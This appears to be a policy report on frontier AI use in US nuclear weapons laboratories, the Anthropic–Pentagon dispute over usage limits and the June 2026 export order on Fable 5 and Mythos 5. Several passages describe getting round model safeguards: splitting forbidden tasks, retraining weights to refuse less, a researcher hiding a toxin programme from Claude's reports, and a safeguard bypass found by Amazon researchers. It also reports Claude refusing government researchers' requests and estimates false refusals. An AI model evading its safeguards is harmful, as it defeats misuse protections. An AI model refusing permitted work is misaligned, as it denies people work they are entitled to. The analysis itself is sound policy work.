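The US nuclear weapons laboratories have the trained scientists, equipment and permission to use frontier models for weapons research. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. According to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought the o3 model's weights in locked metal briefcases that May. A staff member quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* recalled being surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it".

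Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 o3 was running on the classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory said that staff across the national laboratories used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", but gave no measured results. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* also gives none. It reports that 1,500 scientists sent more than 20,000 prompts in one day, which is evidence of interest but not of the quality of the answers.

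The laboratories need the model weights on site because a useful prompt about a warhead contains secrets, which a public API would pass to the supplier. The questions alone can reveal where a design is weak, and a design that meets a secret requirement reveals something about that requirement. OpenAI keeps some influence over the work without seeing all of it. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from researchers with security clearances.

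A foreign laboratory that uses an American model has the same problem but no such arrangement. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports, but Anthropic learned enough to describe the programme. Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets that are useful to defenders, and it often shares its findings with governments.

### Aires Tide

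Aires Tide is the only weapons-laboratory project with published figures. According to Sandia Lab News, it is a test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience in flight. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, he writes that engineers gave a commercial frontier model the specifications and got back thousands of initial designs. Simulations on a supercomputer narrowed these down, the engineers and the model refined the remaining designs, and people made the final choice. Williams does not name the model, but it ran on Venado.

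The claimed savings are large but vary by source. Sampson (2026), in *US engineers develop Aires Tide flight-test vehicle in five months using AI*, compares the vehicle's five-month development with about two years for a conventional project, or roughly a fifth of the time. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* reports the NNSA's claim of one-seventh of the time and one-fifteenth of the cost. Williams puts the saving at perhaps tenfold per flight test. The figures may cover different stages of the project.

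None of them isolates the language model's contribution. The team also used one of the world's fastest supercomputers and a 3D printer weighing more than eight tons. The printer made the whole body in one go, which Williams calls an enormous time-saver in itself. An industry team took most of a year to install the model, though later projects can use the same installation. The laboratories still had to drop the finished vehicle from 32,000 feet twice, NNSA reported.

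Aires Tide is a demonstrator and contains no nuclear material, so it is poor evidence that a model can help develop a warhead faster. Much of the laboratories' other AI work is further from weapons. The 13 projects that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead under the government's $5 billion Genesis Mission focus on areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

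### Who gains from faster design

A state can use a remote model for reading, calculating and coding, but it needs materials, tests and manual skill on site. Although this physical work takes most of the time and money, faster design may still matter a great deal to a mid-level state that has factories and a test range but too few engineers. Anthropic expects states short of engineers to be among those that benefit most, but accepts that materials will often still hold them back. Williams lists scarce engineering talent as a constraint on American weapons too.

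How much a state gains from using a model depends largely on how quickly it can build the next prototype. Suppose a programme needs ten test flights, engineers spend 14 days after each one finding the fault and changing the software, and a model cuts this to two days. If each new rocket takes 30 days to build, the programme shrinks from 440 days to 320, a saving of about a quarter. If the prototype is a small drone that takes one day to build, the programme shrinks from 150 days to 30.

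The opposing view is therefore strongest for cheap drones and for products that are mostly software, such as the program for jamming radars. It is much weaker for ballistic missiles and weakest for nuclear weapons, where the material is the hardest part to get. A mid-level state also has to weigh the risk of making a programme depend on an account that an American company can read and close. An open-weight model avoids that risk, but in Anthropic's simulator the one that did best on the drone tasks was well behind on the harder ones.

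An AI model could save more time in missile development if better simulations reduced the number of test flights needed. But engineers have to check a simulator against real flights before they can trust it. The American laboratories have decades of classified test data for this, while a state that is new to missiles has to collect its own by firing them.

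## The dispute over contract terms between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies use frontier models with the suppliers' permission, usually under conditions the suppliers set. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two of these conditions. It is the most direct test so far of whether a supplier can limit how its own government uses a hosted model.

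### Usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, so the change allowed only some military work.

Anthropic had a looser policy for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to facts the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack people without human control.

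At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies signed contracts with the same ceiling that month.

### From negotiation to ban

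In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

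Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording for three months. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court saw it as an offer to relax the policy. Both descriptions could fit the same proposal, which may have seemed flexible to Anthropic but would make a commander under attack wait for the company to respond.

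Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

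Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Agencies that had taken no part in the dispute, such as the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, stopped using Claude within days.

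Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), concerns the risk that a person will sabotage a product, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over the first designation and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the second.

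The early court decisions conflicted. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

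Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it, and the government dropped its claim that the company had such access. The remaining justification was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused section 3252. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon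 free to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never contested.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA designation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguous wording in the government's favour. The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had apparently objected to a military operation.

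The California court gives a milder account of what appears to be the same operation. It says an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a software contractor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The case depended mainly on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that they cover only malicious acts, like the other acts listed with them. The majority thought they cover any act to "arrange, operate, or control" a product, whatever the motive, according to passages from Anthropic's later petition included in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher,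 2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had stopped government work more than once. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed with Anthropic that FASCSA required malice.

The majority also noted that Anthropic could in theory push updates to the software, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This part of the reasoning looks weak because Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered and can only offer a new one. The law firm also warns that the majority's reading could apply to almost any contractor, such as a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay.

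The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive and did not dispute that Anthropic lacked one. The judges disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought he was responding to failed contract talks. His deadline concerned contract terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But he also barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military business, which supports Lin's view because a contract dispute does not explain it. Lin reviewed that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure.

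### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one because it has overturned panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, although the dissent and the conflicting California ruling also improve Anthropic's chances. The court had published no decision on the request by the end of November.

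The FASCSA designation stands until the court changes the ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors may have to find and report any Anthropic products they use in their work for the Pentagon, and stop using them there if told to. Whether this applies to a contractor's own office work will depend on the case.

Michael shows no sign of softening. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court had found that only two narrower limits remained when talks collapsed. Michael may have been thinking of earlier terms, or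 of those for commercial customers.

Other parts of the government can still buy from Anthropic. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that by 1 December, vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use its Mythos 5.2 model on Amazon's government cloud, including for work covered by US arms export rules. The NSA was also reportedly close to completing a contract with Anthropic that would include a limit on surveillance, which the company had failed to get from the Pentagon as a whole.

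Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could bear the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude after the government's actions. A smaller company that sold mostly to defence customers might have had to give in.

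### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks broke down. OpenAI says its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. Yet its published contract language allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

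The published weapons clause in OpenAI's contract forbids the model to direct weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore adds little to rules the Pentagon must already follow. If the department stopped requiring human control of a certain weapon, the clause would seem to no longer forbid the model to direct it independently. OpenAI disagrees and says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, even if they later change. The full contract may say so clearly, but the only date in the published excerpt is that of a directive on testing weapons.

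On 2 March, after announcing the deal, OpenAI added language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the service. These additions answer part of Anthropic's concern, since the government can buy some data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. But they cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it is debatable whether they apply when a search for data on foreigners also returns data on Americans.

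OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Judging by the published wording, Anthropic's prohibitions were firmer. If OpenAI's agreement works as described, however, OpenAI is better placed to enforce its terms, because it runs its own safeguards and has engineers with security clearances involved. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms and said it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

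Google accepted use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose", with no right to veto lawful government decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for AI on classified networks. (Harris and Cho count eight companies by that date, including Google and xAI.) The agreements weakened every supplier's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could now turn to a competitor if one objected to a use. In September, according to Vincent, Michael gave reporters a different reason for wanting several models. He said that depending on a single one had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind.

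### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can stop officials who break the law, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's options would depend on whose software a unit was using, and they could change whenever a company reconsidered its limits or replaced its managers.

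Contract limits also pose a practical problem, because a limit that looks clear in a contract can be ambiguous in a battle. When a hundred drones are approaching a ship, its defences may have to fire faster than anyone can approve each shot, and the crew needs to know beforehand that the software will keep working. The D.C. Circuit majority took this risk seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That is consistent with its demand, because it objects to a supplier having any say.

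This is a good argument for rejecting Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere, but a much weaker one for penalising Anthropic, because a company does not decide what is lawful by declining to sell something. The accountability is also less direct than it sounds. When an operation is secret, the first people to judge whether it is lawful usually work for the administration that wants to carry it out, and voters may not learn of it for years.

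Anthropic gives a different argument for each limit. On autonomous weapons, it argues that current models are too unreliable. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer has usually seen its model make many mistakes that a customer has not. Anthropic's later simulator tests, in which no model could reliably guide a drone to a camouflaged or dodging vehicle, mildly support this view, although they tested the models as programmers. However, the Pentagon can run its own tests, and this argument for the limit weakens as the models improve.

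Anthropic argues that the law on surveillance lags behind the technology. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If an agency can lawfully buy location records and other commercial data, and an analyst needs a day to build one person's profile from them, profiling a million people would take more than 4,000 analysts working for a year. The agency therefore has to choose whom to profile. A model removes that constraint without any change in the law. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

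If the law is out of date, it is Congress's job to update it, and a limit in one company's contract does not bind its competitors. But Congress has not yet done so, and Anthropic would meanwhile have to supply a tool for uses it considers dangerous. OpenAI's position falls between the two. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that democratic processes should settle many of these questions, and supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

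### Enforcement in an isolated cloud

A supplier can try to enforce a limit on how its model is used through contract wording, refusals trained into the model, monitoring, or withdrawing service. It can use all four on a public API, but in an isolated cloud it loses some of them unless the state cooperates.

The contract still applies there, but Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have to learn of a breach from a contractor, a journalist or the Pentagon itself before it could complain. Even asking about possible misuse can hurt the supplier. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's questions about a military operation as one reason to consider the company a risk. The court did not name the operation, but it may have been the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The military reportedly used Claude in that raid.

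Refusals are trained into the model, so they also work without a connection to the supplier. But they depend on the prompt and the data the model receives, which may not show whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or whether a court has approved the search. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The Pentagon tests each model before using it and can reject one that refuses too often. Anyone who holds the weights may also be able to retrain the model to refuse less, though a contract can forbid this.

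Refusals also block legitimate work. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts serve a forbidden purpose, and a model refuses 90 of those and one in a thousand of the rest. It would refuse about 1,000 permitted requests, so roughly 11 of every 12 refusals would be mistakes. An analyst can usually rephrase a request and try again, but an automated system in combat might not have time.

A company can monitor how a state uses its model only with the state's permission. OpenAI says its own classifiers let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's limits, which would be a considerable advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. But even a cleared engineer who reads every prompt may not know whether a strike or a search was lawful, and may be unable to share classified details with the managers who would have to decide whether to end the contract.

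Withdrawal works slowly, because a supplier cannot switch off a model that the state already has. The supplier can refuse to provide the next version, which matters more the faster models improve. Anthropic never threatened to leave abruptly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. It might not have been free to leave abruptly anyway, because Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

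## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

A supplier can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but not one that runs in a customer's isolated cloud. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government treated a foreigner's access to them as an export that needed a licence. The United States had long controlled exports of weapons, chips and technical documents in this way, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

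### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, reported that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes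 to comply.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order with a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The controls still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for organisations not on the list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

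The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations at first. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to give the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly of serious flaws, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic says these security commitments partly reflect work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded.

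### Two accounts of the flaw

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused.

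Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same task to other models, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including some much weaker ones.

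Anthropic and the government agree that the technique worked but disagree about how much it would help an attacker. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order denied attackers almost nothing that this flaw would have given them, because the other models stayed available. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government may also have feared that one successful bypass would lead to worse ones, though it did not say so in its letter.

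A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a copy of the report in the Miami Herald. This and Sacks's account could both be true if officials learned of the flaw only afterwards. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own researchers thought highly of safeguards that its order treated as inadequate.

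Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws. The fix therefore makes sense as protection against stronger attacks on Fable 5, but it does little to keep this particular ability from anyone.

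### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for making an advanced chip count as technology, whether on paper or in an email.

Sending or taking such an item out of the United States is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export". An engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to a French colleague may therefore need the same licence as for sending it to France. Permanent US residents do not count as foreigners under this rule.

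"Release" is narrower than access. BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

BIS usually controls items by publishing a list. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence immediately and without public consultation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an exporter who does not know that a buyer might use its model to develop a missile. BIS may know more about the buyer, and can tell the exporter that this sale needs a licence. The rule depends on the end use and the end user, so it can cover items that otherwise need no licence.

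Lutnick's letter relied on a rule of this type for military intelligence, which applies to users and uses in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the consultation process for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

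The order also conflicted with three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud companies had relied on ever since. Under those opinions, a customer who uses a program on someone else's server receives the program's results but not the program itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". By this reasoning, the model is not exported when someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt, because only text is sent back and the weights and source code stay on the server.

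Harvard Law Review expects the government to reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model through distillation. It rejects this argument by analogy to object code, which the rule exempts even though people can reverse-engineer it. The analogy is persuasive for ordinary users, since a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet learns nothing about how to build Fable 5. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that collects millions of answers to copy the model, but a worldwide ban on foreigners does not distinguish between the two.

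### Weights, access, answers and computing power

A government can try to control four different things when it restricts a model, and the state of the law differs for each. Much of the confusion about the order comes from treating them as a single thing called "the model".

| Object of control | What a foreign user gets | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy that runs without the supplier | No longer on the control list, but some end uses still need a licence |
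| The running model | Answers, while the supplier allows access | No general rule, and the June order is no longer in force |
| The answers | Text, code or designs | Arguably controlled when the content is |
| Rented computing power | The use of chips in someone else's data centre | Licence needed above a threshold for China and some other countries |

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of certain models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS permanently removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was the department's only listed control on sending a whole model abroad, and its removal came five months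 after the department treated a foreigner's conversation with Fable 5 as an export.

That is odd but perhaps not reckless, because developers such as Anthropic have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and BIS can still send another letter. Older rules also forbid exporting any American software or technology without a licence if the exporter knows it will help a foreign missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

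A control on weights would have affected foreign employees who work on the weights directly, but not Fable 5's ordinary users, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include the researchers needed to fix a safety flaw.

The government's rules on "support" might have given it a better legal basis for controlling the running model. According to CSET, these rules restrict what American people and companies do for certain foreign weapons programmes, even when they export nothing. In December 2022, Congress let BIS extend such rules to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. Since support includes services, BIS would not need to show that a hosted model's answer is an export. But a rule like this works only against customers the supplier can recognise, and intelligence services can hide behind contractors or false names.

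### Answers as technical data

Some of a model's answers might be exports even if access to the model is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law depends on the content of information, regardless of who or what wrote it. A detailed design for a missile guidance system would be controlled technical data whether it came from an engineer or a chatbot. Such weapons data falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules that the State Department enforces.

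The article reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. According to an expert on the regulations, every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The institute did not try to get around safeguards. It also did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test is better evidence of a legal problem than of help to a weapons programme.

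Both sets of rules exempt public information. Just Security argues that a model trained on public text can still produce answers outside that exemption, because it can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and an answer to one person is not a publication. This seems right for a new design, but a lot of what a model tells an engineer will be in a textbook. Someone has to compare each answer with the published literature to know whether it is already public.

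If the argument holds, the exporter is the company that runs the model, and it can be liable even when a user has tricked the model into answering. The company could hardly comply in full. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result also depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can lie about. A filter that blocked everything doubtful would make the model useless to civilian engineers, because controlled technology includes parts of aerospace, manufacturing and computing.

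Rozenshtein thinks the government could rely on dangerous answers from Fable 5 to justify controlling it. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information they might produce. To justify banning all foreign access because of some answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

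### The November rule on rented chips

Since the export order ended, the government has not issued a general rule on access to hosted models, but it has issued one on the chips that run them. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this, and the rule took effect four days later (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

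The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points on a BIS scale that adds up the performance of all the chips involved. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so around 750 of them would reach the limit. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

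The rule covers hosted models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a licence is also required to use the rented chips to train or supply models for the restricted customers. A data centre in Malaysia that runs a popular model for Chinese companies could need one. An intelligence officer with a single account uses a tiny part of 750 chips, so the rule hinders training a large model much more than using one.

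This rule controls the supply and use of the hardware, and chips are clearly goods, so BIS has a firmer legal basis than it had in June. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, because the rule also seems to regulate the service of providing computing power. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

### Congress and the courts

Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed he had. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). BIS had argued for the bill, which weakens any claim that the bureau did not need new legislation.

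The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on China and chips to the annual defence act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names the three, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, BIS would still have to show that a model is an item it may control.

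Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in Washington, claiming that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the model's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from certain controls.

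The government lifted the order a week later, and there is no sign that a judge has ruled on the case. The court may decide it has nothing left to rule on, because Legion asked it to cancel an order that is no longer in force.

Anthropic did not sue over this order, although it was already suing the government over the supply chain designation. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by cooperating. One quick settlement is weak evidence for a general rule, but Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks, while its case against the Pentagon was still going on six months later. Because Anthropic settled, no court has decided whether the government may issue a similar order again.

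### A fast but blunt instrument

The order cut off Fable 5's users the same evening, because one company controlled every server connection to the models. Nobody had to find the users, inspect a shipment or persuade another government. If a state had instead downloaded an open-weight model three days earlier, it would still have had that model.

The order was also very broad. Anthropic says it deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Even if 10,000 of them had worked for hostile military intelligence services, the order would have cut off at least 20,000 other people for each one, including people who defend against cyberattacks. Security chiefs at companies such as Nvidia and Adobe asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

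Better identity checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. But nationality is a poor indicator of who is dangerous. An order enforced this way would cut off a Canadian lawyer who answers truthfully but not a Russian intelligence officer using an American's account.

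The order was more useful to the government as a means of pressure. In under three weeks, Anthropic built a new filter and offered officials closer cooperation on future models. OpenAI, which had received no public order, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners the government had approved. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can choose whether to show the government new models before release, but they now know what could happen if they refuse.

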